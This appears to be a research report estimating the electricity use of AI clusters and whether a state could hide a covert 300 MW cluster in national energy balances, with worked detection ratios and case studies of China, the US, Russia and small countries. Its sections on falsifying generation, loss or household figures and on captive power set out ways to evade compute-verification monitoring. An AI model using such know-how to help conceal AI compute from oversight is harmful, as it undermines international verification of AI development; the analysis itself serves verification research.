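# Hiding an AI cluster's electricity use in national grid and energy statistics

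## How much power does a large AI cluster need, and how do countries count electricity?

An AI cluster is a large set of specialised chips, wired together in one or more buildings, that trains or runs AI models. Several groups have proposed international agreements to cap how much of this computing a state may use, because they fear that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from the possibility that some governments will see a strategic advantage in breaking such an agreement, and they assume the likely cheats are wealthy and skilled states.

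A state that cheats has to run a covert cluster of chips it has not declared. It can put the cluster underground or in a dull-looking building, and it can keep the staff quiet, but the chips use electricity for as long as they run. Countries count their electricity and publish the totals, so outside analysts (foreign governments, international bodies, researchers) could compare what the host state generated with what its homes and factories used, and look for a gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, five of which include some form of power monitoring. Whether comparing the totals would reveal a cluster depends on how much electricity the cluster uses and how carefully the host state keeps its accounts.

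### From chips to megawatts

Analysts usually measure AI computing in units of the H100, a chip that NVIDIA sells for data centres. They convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic per second. NVIDIA rates one H100 at up to 700 watts, but the chip runs in a server that also needs power for ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans. NVIDIA's eight-chip server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, nearly twice the chip's own rating.

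Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW, a million watts), which is the same 1,275 watts per H100 scaled up (100,000 × 1,275 W = 127.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten use about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,000 watts each. Both pairs cite the same NVIDIA data sheet, so the gap more likely comes from Koopmanschap and Barten rounding 12.75 MW down to 10 MW than from only one pair counting cooling. Neither figure includes power for cooling or the rest of the building.

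That omission matters here, because the meter at the gate measures everything behind it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* supplies the missing factors. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company papers.) It multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment, which gives what the industry calls IT power. Then it multiplies IT power by a further 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for everyone else, to cover cooling, power conversion and lighting:

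facility power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × (1.2 to 1.4)

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 145 MW of IT power and 174 to 203 MW for the whole site, a third to a half more than Scher and Thiergart's figure. A cluster of 10,000 would need 17 to 20 MW for the whole site, close to double the round number. A state that buries or disguises its cooling plant would probably need at least the upper end of these ranges.

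Newer chips draw more power each but use less energy per calculation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a site that the company SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, puts the first phase there at about 110,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 processors on roughly 210 MW of server power. That is 1.9 kilowatts per processor, about 50% more than an H100 with its share of the server. Each GB200 processor does about two and a half times as much computing as an H100, so the phase counts as 278,000 H100-equivalents on 239 MW of IT power. That is 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.45 for an actual H100. Energy per calculation falls over successive generations because smaller transistors switch with less energy and designers give more of the chip to the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use.

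Scher and Thiergart cite an increase in performance per watt of about 60 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives roughly 40 per cent. At those rates, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing halves every eighteen months to two years. This makes a cluster of a given computing capacity easier to hide, but only for someone who can get the new chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. A host state that depends on chips like these has to hide a much larger load for the same computing.

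### The reference cluster

Companies run all the sites in the table openly. The first three are the largest that Epoch AI tracks, and the figures for the fourth come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The last column is the first column divided by the second.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
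| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 | 276,000 | 1.23 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so a site listed at 340 MW could well be a 250 MW site.

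Now take a covert cluster that draws 300 MW at the gate, day and night, with cooling and everything else included. Call it the reference cluster. With cooling added, Horinger probably needs 200 to 240 MW and Colossus 1 somewhere between 410 and 480 MW, so the reference cluster sits between the two. It is a serious installation, though well short of the largest: Colossus 2 needs at least five times as much. How much computing 300 MW buys depends on the chips:

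- with H100s, about 150,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents;
- with the chips in Colossus 2, about 250,000 to 300,000;
- with the Ascend chips in Horinger, about 100,000 to 120,000.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the reference cluster uses 300 × 8,760 = 2,628,000 megawatt-hours, or about 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh). A megawatt measures power at one moment, while a terawatt-hour measures energy over time. One TWh is the energy from a million megawatts of power sustained for one hour. Some of the evidence discussed later bears on the 300 MW and some on the 2.6 TWh.

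Koopmanschap and Barten describe the load of a computing site as high, continuous and flat, whereas most commercial buildings use far less electricity at night. Over a whole year, though, Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with equipment for 300 MW would then use 1.6 to 2.1 TWh a year, and a site that averaged 300 MW would need equipment for 375 to 500 MW. The figure of 2.6 TWh assumes a constant draw of 300 MW, so it is on the high side for a site of this size. If 2.6 TWh can be hidden in national statistics, the smaller amounts can be too.

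### The electricity balance

Every country with a working statistics office compiles a yearly electricity balance, in which generation plus imports must equal consumption plus exports plus losses. Here is one for an invented mid-sized country.

| Line | TWh | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross generation | 306.0 | Meters at power stations |
| Plants' own use | −14.0 | Power station operators |
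| Imports | +12.0 | Meters on cross-border lines |
| Exports | −4.0 | Meters on cross-border lines |
| **Supply** | **300.0** | Sum of the lines above |
| Grid losses | 18.0 | Network companies, usually by subtraction |
| Industry | 125.0 | Suppliers' bills and surveys |
| Homes | 78.0 | Suppliers' bills |
| Services, including data centres | 60.0 | Suppliers' bills and surveys |
| Transport, farming and other | 17.8 | Suppliers' bills and surveys |
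| **Statistical difference** | **1.2** | Supply minus all the uses |

Gross generation is all the electricity that generators produce. Power stations use part of it themselves to run pumps, fans and coal mills, and only the rest reaches the grid. The next lines are imports and exports, which are hard for a host state to falsify because the grid company across the border has its own meter and its own copy of the reading.

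The figures in the lower half of the account, for losses and consumption, are less reliable. Grid losses include energy lost as heat in the wires, stolen electricity and unmetered use. Network companies seldom measure these losses directly. They calculate them by subtracting the electricity they billed from the electricity that entered the network. Figures for consumption by sector come mostly from bills, which suppliers sort by type of customer. The sorting can be rough, so a workshop in somebody's house may count as a home.

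The statistical difference is the amount that the other lines don't explain. It arises because the top and bottom halves of the account come from different companies, which read different meters on different dates. An honestly compiled balance nearly always has one. If the difference is exactly zero year after year, somebody has usually adjusted another line to make the two halves match.

If the reference cluster were connected to this country's grid without being reported, power stations would have to send out another 2.6 TWh (slightly more, to cover the extra losses), so supply would rise to about 302.6 TWh. Recorded consumption would stay the same. The statistical difference would therefore rise from 1.2 to 3.8 TWh or, if the network companies work out losses by subtraction, losses would rise from 18.0 to 20.6 TWh. To avoid both, somebody would have to falsify another entry, either by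 adding 2.6 TWh to a consumer who did not use it or by taking 2.6 TWh off generation. The cluster would still be less than 1 per cent of supply, so whether anyone would notice the gap depends on how large such gaps are in ordinary years.

Power stations, network companies and suppliers report their figures to an energy ministry, a regulator or an industry association. The statistics office, or sometimes the ministry itself, assembles them into the national balance. The government then sends its figures to the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that publishes balances for most countries in a common format. The agency relies mostly on these submissions and does not read meters itself. Its statisticians check that the figures add up, compare them with earlier years, send back questions and estimate what is missing.

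The totals in the national yearbook and the agency's tables come from the same data, so a match between them doesn't confirm either one. If a power station reports a false figure, the error will carry through to the agency's tables unless it conflicts with something else in the account.

### What the grid operator records

The yearly balance is a summary compiled months after the electricity is used. The grid operator, the company that runs the high-voltage network from a control room, has a different kind of record, and physics limits what can be left out of it.

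Batteries and pumped reservoirs can store some energy, but at every moment the power going into an electricity network must match what users draw plus what the wires lose. When users draw more than generators supply, the generators slow down slightly and the network's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. Automatic controls then raise the output of some power stations within seconds. When a 300 MW cluster switches on, power stations, batteries or foreign suppliers must deliver another 300 MW, whether or not anybody in the control room knows what the load is.

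Instruments at power stations and large substations report to the control room every few seconds, so the extra output goes on record. So, almost certainly, does the place where it leaves the network. A 300 MW load is far too big for an ordinary street supply and needs a substation of its own or a large share of one. (Epoch AI treats a nearby substation as one of three features that, taken together, mark out an AI data centre in satellite images; the others are cooling equipment and rows of backup generators.)

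A grid load can therefore be missing from the published yearly totals but will still appear in the operator's own data. A government could order the operator to delete or relabel the readings afterwards, but the engineers who balance the system would have to cooperate, since they cannot run a network on false readings.

Grid operators are subject to the host state's laws, and the state often owns them. Some publish total demand hour by hour, while others publish almost nothing, and the published data has already been processed. Foreign analysts are therefore least likely to see the full version of the record that is hardest to falsify.

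All this assumes that the cluster is on the grid. Captive generation, meaning power stations that supply their owner directly, can replace some or all of the electricity it would draw from the grid. Colossus 2 got started quickly because its owner installed natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, and they think this suggests that substantial covert generation may be possible. Epoch AI observes that even sites with their own power plant almost always connect to the grid eventually, but those are commercial sites with no reason to stay off it.

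If a cluster and its power plant have no grid connection, the control room has nothing to record. The yearly statistics should include captive power stations, since their owners are supposed to file returns, but an owner who wants to hide a cluster will not file one. The national balance would still add up because it would omit both the plant's generation and the cluster's consumption, leaving the statistical difference at 1.2 TWh. Outside analysts could not detect such a cluster by comparing supply with use, so they would have to find the power plant or the fuel that goes into it.

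## How large a load disappears in the errors of a country's electricity figures?

If a covert cluster does draw on the grid, outside analysts can look for the gap it leaves in the electricity balance by doing a subtraction of their own. The amount left over is the residual:

residual = estimated generation + imports − exports − grid losses − all explained consumption

Generation here excludes the electricity that power stations use themselves. Explained consumption is all the electricity use the analysts can identify, either from suppliers' bills or from what they know about the country's smelters, railways and homes.

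The statistical difference in official accounts comes from almost the same calculation. *Electricity information* (2026), the guide to the International Energy Agency's electricity database, defines it as supply minus losses, minus the consumption recorded in surveys of users. Analysts who calculate a residual can also replace any of the host state's figures, including generation, with their own estimates.

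Analysts often need a loss figure from somewhere other than the published statistics, such as one based on the network's loss rate in earlier years. The US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025), for example, calculates losses by subtraction, so using its figure always gives a residual of zero.

### When a residual counts as a detection

Every entry in the formula has an error, and if the errors are independent, the error of the residual is the square root of the sum of their squares. Take the invented country with a supply of 300 TWh. Suppose analysts know its generation to within 0.9 TWh, its net imports to within 0.1, its losses to within 1.0 and its explained consumption to within 1.1. (These are standard errors: the true value lies within that distance about two times in three.) The error of the residual is then

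√(0.9² + 0.1² + 1.0² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.7 TWh

or about 0.6 per cent of supply. The detection ratio is the hidden load divided by this error. For the reference cluster it is 2.6 / 1.7, or about 1.5.

Analysts would compare a country's residual with its usual value and raise an alarm when the excess passed some multiple of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, an alarm set at twice the error goes off by chance 2.3 per cent of the time, so analysts watching 40 countries that were hiding nothing would wrongly suspect about one a year. An alarm set at three times the error would reduce that to about one every 18 years.

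The stricter alarm also misses more clusters. A cluster with a ratio of exactly 3 would set it off only half the time, because chance errors push the residual down as often as up. A cluster with a ratio of 1.5 would set it off about one year in fifteen. Catching a cluster in 98 years out of 100 requires a ratio of 5, which is a reasonable standard for detection.

### The reference cluster in large and small countries

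Assume for the moment that the error is 0.5 per cent of consumption everywhere.

| Yearly consumption (TWh) | Error (TWh) | Cluster's share of consumption | Detection ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.03% | 0.05 |
| 334 (average Chinese province) | 1.7 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.6% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 13% | 26 |

The reference cluster is far too small to stand out in the largest country, where a hidden load would have to draw about 28,500 MW, nearly a hundred times as much, to reach a ratio of 5. With the same percentage error, the reference cluster reaches a ratio of 5 in a country using about 105 TWh a year and a ratio of 3 in one using about 175 TWh. In a country using 20 TWh, the residual is hardly needed to detect the cluster, because the cluster would use an eighth of all the electricity.

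The provincial row divides China's 2025 consumption by its 31 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities. The ratio would be about 3 for a province half the average size and about 0.8 for one twice the average size. Detection looks far easier at this level than at the national level, but the provincial calculation also needs data on power crossing provincial borders, and neighbouring provinces answer to the same government, unlike a foreign grid company. A state could also lower the ratio in each province by splitting the load among several.

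### What the published figures look like

The 0.5 per cent is only an assumption, and China's accounts don't support it. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), the official communiqué on the 2025 economy, gives a preliminary figure of 10,575 TWh for generation. According to China Information News (2026), a newspaper that the bureau runs, the National Energy Administration counted consumption of 10,368 TWh. The gap of 207 TWh is 2 per cent of consumption, or as much electricity as 79 reference clusters use.

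Grid losses can't be the main explanation. The EIA's *How much electricity is lost in electricity transmission and distribution* estimates that American networks lose about 5 per cent of the electricity they carry. Power stations also use some of the electricity they generate. A gap of 2 per cent is too small to cover both, so the Chinese consumption total must already include most of them. The remaining explanations are net exports, small generators that only one of the two agencies counts, and error, and the published totals don't separate these.

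China's generation totals can differ widely depending only on which producers they cover. In January 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics also published a narrower count, limited to larger industrial firms, of 9,716 TWh generated in 2025, which is 859 TWh below the communiqué's figure. The narrower count grew by 2.2 per cent over the year and the broader one by 4.8 per cent.

The American figures are much more precise, but their errors could still hide the reference cluster. In April 2025 the EIA put the previous year's sales to customers at 3,962 TWh and its "losses and unaccounted for" at 220 TWh, a category it defines to include estimation error and mismatched reporting periods. By November, the EIA's *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) had revised sales up to 3,975 TWh and generation up by about 5 TWh. If the trade figures did not change, losses fall to about 212 TWh. That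 8 TWh correction is only 0.2 per cent of American consumption, but it is three times the reference cluster's annual use. The true error is probably larger, because revisions show only the errors that somebody later corrected.

Sector figures were revised more than the total. The first estimate of 2024 commercial sales, which include sales to most American data centres, was 1,434 TWh. The EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) gives 1,451 TWh. The increase of 17 TWh is more than six times a reference cluster's annual use, and it is in the category where an analyst would look for such a cluster.

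Kazakhstan is close to the size at which the cluster should become visible. The energy ministry, quoted by Воробьева in *Electricity Consumption in Kazakhstan Increased by 3.8% in 2025*, put consumption at 124.6 TWh and generation at 123.1 TWh. An error of 0.5 per cent would be 0.6 TWh, for a ratio of 4.2. But consumption exceeds generation by 1.5 TWh, which leaves no obvious room for losses, so the consumption figure is probably a supply-side total of generation plus net imports, with losses included. If so, the 124.6 TWh would already include a covert cluster on the Kazakh grid, and comparing the two published numbers could not expose it. Analysts would need consumption by sector, compiled from bills.

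On a very small grid, even poor accounts can reveal a large hidden load. The United Nations' figures for Moldova balance to the gigawatt-hour in every year from 2017 to 2022, so somebody probably adjusted one entry, most likely losses, to make them balance. Even so, losses stayed between 0.40 and 0.46 TWh, or 9.4 to 10.3 per cent of supply. If the reference cluster had been on the grid in 2022 but not reported, recorded losses would have risen from 0.46 to 3.1 TWh.

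Albania and Kyrgyzstan are only a little larger. *Balance of electric power, 2025*, from the Albanian statistics office INSTAT, puts the electricity available to the country at 8.3 TWh. The news site mts.kg reported that Kyrgyz output rose by 0.68 TWh, or 4.5 per cent, in 2025, which implies a total of about 15.7 TWh. Kyrgyzstan was already rationing electricity, and by November 2025 the authorities had banned evening outdoor lighting at government buildings. Supplying another 300 MW there would have been a problem for the whole country.

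| Country and year | Electricity (TWh) | Cluster's share | Ratio at 0.5% error | Change on previous year (TWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, 2025 | 10,368 | 0.03% | 0.05 | +494 |
| United States, 2025 | 4,058 | 0.06% | 0.13 | +83 |
| Kazakhstan, 2025 | 124.6 | 2.1% | 4.2 | +4.6 |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2025 | 15.7 | 17% | 33 | +0.7 |
| Albania, 2025 | 8.3 | 31% | 63 | +0.2 |
| Moldova, 2022 | 4.5 | 58% | 116 | −0.1 |

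(The second column gives consumption for China and Kazakhstan, sales for the United States, output for Kyrgyzstan and supply for the other two. These don't measure quite the same thing, but the differences between countries are so large that it hardly matters.)

Russia, Iran and the Gulf states are harder to judge because the international tables have less detail on them. None is an IEA member, accession or association country. In the April 2026 edition of the agency's database, the balances for such countries had eight lines, compared with 55 for members and closer partners. These reduced balances were complete only to 2023, and some of the provisional totals for 2024 were the agency's estimates.

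Independent figures for electricity losses are hard to find. The United Nations energy yearbook puts losses in one column with the energy industry's own use and the power that goes into pumped storage, so a reader can't separate the losses to test them. The loss rates in the World Bank's *Electric power transmission and distribution losses (% of output)* come from the IEA.

The IEA's *World Energy Balances* (2025) notes that countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, submit data voluntarily and often use their own definitions. These countries don't always report captive generation, and their totals may leave out illegal consumption. For such a country, an error of 0.5 per cent is probably optimistic. If the error were 2 per cent, the ratio in a country using 100 TWh would fall from 5.3 to 1.3, and the cluster's load would disappear in the error.

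A host state could also hide a military cluster without falsifying any figures, by entering its electricity use in the IEA's "not elsewhere specified" row, which covers all military consumption and anything a country has not assigned to a sector. The residual would then be zero, and analysts would have to ask why that row had grown.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The benefit of a longer data series depends on the kind of error it contains. Random error pushes the figures up in one year and down in another. For instance, the EIA's electricity surveys rely partly on samples, and its *Supporting Statement for Electric Surveys* uses the relative standard error to measure how far a sample's results may be off by chance. If errors of this kind are independent from year to year, averaging over *n* years divides them by √*n*. For the average Chinese province, with an error of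 1.7 TWh, four years of data would raise the ratio of the load to the error from 1.6 to about 3.1. For the whole of China, with an error of 50 TWh, analysts would need more than 3,000 years of data to reach the same ratio.

Billing dates cause an error that shrinks faster over several years. Suppliers bill some December electricity use in January, so that energy is missing from one year's figures and appears in the next year's. Over several years, these errors cancel except at the start and end of the period. US quarterly figures for 2024 show the effect. Recorded losses fell from 61 TWh in the second quarter to 53 TWh in the third, although supply rose from 1,046 to 1,220 TWh and wires lose more when they carry more. Much of the 61 TWh was probably electricity used for air conditioning in June that suppliers had not yet billed.

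Systematic error has the same sign every year, so averaging doesn't remove it. A type of meter that reads half a per cent low will do so for as long as it stays in service, and theft reduces metered consumption every year. The main American tables leave out generators smaller than one megawatt, so the EIA estimates the output of rooftop solar panels and other small arrays separately, at 85 TWh for 2024. A relative standard error covers only sampling error, so it includes none of these.

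The gap between China's generation and consumption totals is probably of this systematic kind. It was 207 TWh in 2025, about 2 per cent of consumption, and it seems to change little from year to year, since the official growth rates for 2025 (4.8 per cent for generation, 5.0 for consumption) imply a gap of between 207 and 226 TWh in 2024.

### Steps in the residual

A steady error is less of a problem for analysts who look for changes. If they subtract last year's residual from this year's, whatever was the same in both years cancels out, and the load of a cluster that started up in between remains in the difference.

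Suppose that thieves in a country using 100 TWh a year take about 4 TWh, that analysts know this only to within 3 TWh, and that random error adds another 0.4 TWh. If the analysts look at the level of the residual, the ratio of the cluster's use to the uncertainty is 2.6 / 3.0, or about 0.9. If they look at the change from the previous year, the uncertainty about theft cancels out. The random errors of the two years combine to 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57 TWh, and the ratio rises to 4.6. Comparing the new year with the average of the previous five would raise it to 6.

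The method misses a cluster that was already running when the analysts' series begins, because it leaves no step. One that grows over three years leaves three small steps, and by the time they add up to a noticeable change, the amount of theft may have changed as well. Some steps also come from changes in the statistics rather than in electricity use. The IEA warns that breaks in its series are unavoidable as countries change their coverage and methods, and analysts who compare a preliminary year with a final one can mistake an ordinary revision for a new load.

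A step in demand also stands out only when other demand is steady. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts growth in world electricity demand at around 3 per cent in 2025, down from 4.4 per cent in 2024, when heat waves raised consumption. China's consumption grew by about 494 TWh in 2025, equivalent to adding the reference cluster's yearly demand every two days.

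US commercial electricity sales varied less until recently. They were almost the same in 2019 as in 2016, though they still changed by 14 to 29 TWh in single years. They rose by about 43 TWh in 2024 and again in 2025.

Data centres are part of the reason, and they are the worst kind of background because they resemble the cluster that analysts are looking for. Enerdata's *China's electricity demand rose by 5% in 2025* reports that power use in the digital economy and new technologies rose by 30 per cent. In a country whose declared data centres used 10 TWh, growth at that rate would add 3 TWh in a year, more than the reference cluster uses. This growth does not add to the residual if suppliers meter the new sites and classify them correctly, because supply and explained consumption rise together. But if analysts have to estimate data-centre use themselves and are unsure whether it grew by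 20 or 40 per cent, they add an error of about 1 TWh to the residual.

Such estimates are rough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and they think even that is probably an undercount. They also report that the EIA identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At full power those sites would use 90 TWh a year, so a 3 per cent error in that figure would be as large as the reference cluster's annual use.

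A commercial data centre whose supplier files its return late, or under the wrong heading, leaves the same step in the residual as a covert one. Where a country opens a dozen large sites a year, a new step of 2.6 TWh is far more likely to be a late return than a violation, even if the residual is accurate enough to show it. Waiting helps to tell them apart, because the step disappears when a late return arrives. But the American figures for 2024 did not settle until November 2025, and the IEA's complete balances for countries outside the agency run more than two years behind, so a covert cluster could finish a lot of work in the meantime.

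## Could a government falsify the figures?

So far the host state has only kept quiet and relied on the ordinary errors in its energy accounts to hide the cluster. In a country that uses 100 TWh a year, those errors might be too small to hide it, and the government might decide to alter the accounts.

The balance limits how a government can falsify the figures. With the reference cluster on its grid, the invented country's generation rises from 306.0 to 308.6 TWh. To keep the statistical difference at its usual 1.2 TWh, officials have to take the extra 2.6 TWh off generation or add it to losses, to some group of consumers or to exports. Each change makes the altered line conflict with another record.

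| Altered line | True figure (TWh) | Published figure (TWh) | Conflicting record | People who would have to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | 308.6 | 306.0 | Fuel deliveries, plant emissions | Plant managers, fuel buyers, the control room |
| Grid losses | 18.0 | 20.6 | Loss rates of earlier years, engineers' estimates | Metering and accounts staff at the network company |
| Homes (or another sector) | 78.0 | 80.6 | Bills and, for industry, factory output | Billing staff at the suppliers |
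| Exports | 4.0 | 6.6 | The neighbour's import figures | Customs officials, the neighbour's grid company |

### Altering one line

Fuel use is the main check on generation figures. A coal plant burns roughly 0.4 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour, so supplying the reference cluster takes about a million tonnes a year, or nearly 3,000 tonnes a day. China mined 4.83 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Business Day's *China’s fossil‑fuelled power drops for first time in 10 years* (2026). The cluster's coal would be 0.02 per cent of that, too little to show in national figures.

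A false figure from a single plant could be easy to detect. A 1,000 MW coal plant running at 60 per cent of capacity generates about 5.3 TWh a year. If its manager left 2.6 TWh out of the return, the plant would seem to burn 0.8 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.4, which no competent operator would believe. If the managers of 40 such plants each left out 1.2 per cent, apparent fuel use would rise only from 0.400 to 0.405 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and ordinary changes in coal quality would hide that, but all 40 would have to file false returns. Hydroelectric plants buy no fuel, so analysts would need river flows and reservoir levels to check their output.

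The easiest way to falsify the figures is to overstate losses, and in some countries this would happen without anyone altering a figure. Rosstat's *Официальная статистическая методология формирования Баланса производства и потребления электроэнергии* (2025), the official method of Russia's statistics service, calculates losses by subtraction and has no line for a statistical difference, so an unreported cluster's electricity use would be counted as losses.

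A cluster hidden in the figures for grid losses would still leave a trace. Russian companies report, on one form, their actual losses, their technological losses (mostly heat in the wires and equipment) and the losses that regulators allowed for when they set tariffs. A covert cluster would raise the actual losses and barely touch the other two, so it would look like theft or faulty meters. In the invented country, losses would rise from 6.0 to 6.8 per cent of supply in a single year. Where network companies must buy the power they lose, 2.6 TWh at $50 per megawatt-hour would cost them $130 million a year, and their accountants would want an explanation.

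Adding the energy to a sector's reported consumption works best when outsiders can't measure the sector's output. Steel and cement have known energy needs per tonne, and a government that overstated an aluminium smelter's electricity use would also have to overstate its metal production. Hiding the energy in household consumption is safer, because an extra 2.6 TWh would raise that total by 3.3 per cent, about as much as a hot summer might. Offices and shops are nearly as good, although the suppliers' revenue would not match the electricity they claimed to have sold.

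Exports are the worst place to hide the electricity, because the false figure would be 65 per cent above the true one and the neighbouring country's meters would disprove it. A government might also have to involve a second domestic agency. Rosstat collects most lines of the balance from that one company form, but takes electricity imports and exports, country by country, from the customs service.

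The government also has to choose where to insert the false figure. If a plant manager puts it in the plant's return, every higher total will include it and the published tables will agree, but the manager, the fuel buyers and the control room will all know the return is false. An official who changes the national total can work almost alone, but the returns from plants and regions will no longer add up to it. Russia's method provides for regional balances as well as a national one, so anyone who added up the regions would find the change.

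### China's coal figures

Researchers found a large discrepancy in China's energy statistics by adding up the provincial figures. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes an energy balance for the country and one for each province, and in principle the provinces should sum to the national figure. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China’s carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated carbon dioxide emissions from both sets for 1997 to 2010. For 2010, the 30 provinces in the study reported using a total of 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal, which was 747 million tonnes, or 24 per cent, more than the 3,163 million tonnes in the national balance. Total energy use differed by 20 per cent.

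The bureau's official explanation was that the provinces and the central government used different factors to convert fuels into a common energy unit. That can't account for the coal gap, which is measured in tonnes, before any conversion.

Guan and colleagues blame part of the discrepancy on poor record-keeping. Small firms produced 31 per cent of China's coal in 2009, and most had neither records nor staff qualified to report their energy use. Many small mines that the government had ordered to close had reopened or moved elsewhere. The provincial balances for 2009 were also inconsistent, with 3,512 million tonnes of coal consumption against 2,990 million of supply, a difference of 522 million tonnes.

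Local officials also had reasons to misreport the figures. Their superiors judged them mainly on economic growth, and Guan and colleagues argue that the officials overstated output and then reported enough energy use to match. In 2010 the provinces' economic output added up to about 9 per cent more than the national figure, while the provincial and national totals for cement, pig iron and steel differed by only 2 to 3 per cent. The central government, however, had promised to improve energy efficiency by 20 per cent between 2006 and 2010, which created pressure to report less coal use. The provincial totals for coal use were therefore probably too high and the national total too low.

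The bureau later raised its national total for coal consumption. EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) reported that the new figures for 2000 to 2013 were up to 14 per cent higher by energy content, and that the bureau's publication gave no specific explanation. In tonnes, the 2012 figure rose from 3.53 to 4.12 billion, or almost 17 per cent, according to Space Daily's *China raises coal use figure by hundreds of millions of tonnes*.

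David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, quoted by the American environmental group NRDC, pointed out that the "statistical error" line in China's coal balance had grown from 55 million tonnes in 2009 to 274 million in 2012. More coal was available each year than the listed users accounted for, and a covert cluster would leave the same kind of gap in an electricity balance. In China's case, the cause was a great many uncounted users, mostly in industry. The growing error was a warning, and it was one reason the 2013 economic census looked closely at energy use. A state hiding a cluster would also have to keep it out of its own census.

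Coal is harder to count than electricity because it passes through thousands of small mines and boilers, whereas large power stations have meters. In Guan and colleagues' breakdown, coal for power generation made up only 2 per cent of the 747 million tonnes, but that is still about 15 million tonnes, enough to run some 14 reference clusters for a year.

### False reports from power stations

In June 2012, during an economic slowdown, the Taipei Times (2012) reported claims by power industry executives that local and provincial officials in China had forced power plant managers to hide from Beijing how far electricity demand had fallen. Managers were to report a decline as no change, according to a chief executive in The Fiscal Times' *China's Economy Down More Than We Thought* (2012). Record stocks of unused coal at the country's biggest storage areas supported the claims, since coal should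 not have piled up like this if the plants were burning as much as they reported.

These are allegations from executives, but they describe the bottom-up method, in which a false figure starts at the plant and passes into every later total, though the coal reveals it. The local officials allegedly overstated electricity use to make their economies look more active, and Beijing was among those they deceived. A state with a covert cluster would instead understate its use to hide the cluster.

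*China Data Fraud Spreads* (Lelyveld, 2012) reports that China's statistics bureau tried to bypass local officials by ordering 700,000 companies to send their data straight to Beijing. A press article quoted on the blog hsu.cy (2025) cites an estimate that the bureau cut local figures by an average of 5 per cent of national output each year from the mid-2000s, and still did not remove all the exaggeration. Direct reporting would make it easier for a government to hide a cluster, since fewer local officials would handle the figures.

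Satellite measurements can be used to check reports from individual plants. In July 2014 China lowered the limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal plants from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200, and to 50 in its most polluted and crowded regions. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected the hourly readings that 256 plants in four provinces uploaded from instruments in their chimneys. They compared the change in these readings after the limits changed with NASA satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide within 35 kilometres of each plant. They included only the 35 plants that each made up at least half of the generating capacity within that radius, to limit the effect of neighbouring plants on the measurements.

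| Isolated plants | Fall in chimney readings | Fall in satellite readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 35 | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| In regions with the 200 mg limit | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| In regions with the 50 mg limit | 51% | Close to zero |

(The study measures these changes in logarithms. A fall of 51 on that scale is about 40 per cent in ordinary terms.)

Where the new limit was mild, both the chimney and satellite readings fell. Where it was strict, the chimney readings fell most, but the satellite detected no drop. Some plants in the strict regions may have tampered with their instruments or data, since they had the most to gain. The study doesn't prove this, because the sample was small and chimney instruments measure concentration, whereas a satellite picks up every source in the circle. Plants in the strict regions also reported breaking the new limit in about half of their hourly readings,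 which would be odd if they could falsify data freely.

The comparison needed dozens of plants and more than two years of data to find an average difference, and it could not have shown which plant was responsible. To find the power supplying a covert cluster, analysts would have to estimate the output of individual plants.

### Changes made by the central government

In March 2026 China's central government itself changed a figure. The country had promised to cut its carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of economic output, by 18 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The annual reports added up to a cut of 12.4 per cent, but the new five-year plan put it at 17.7 per cent.

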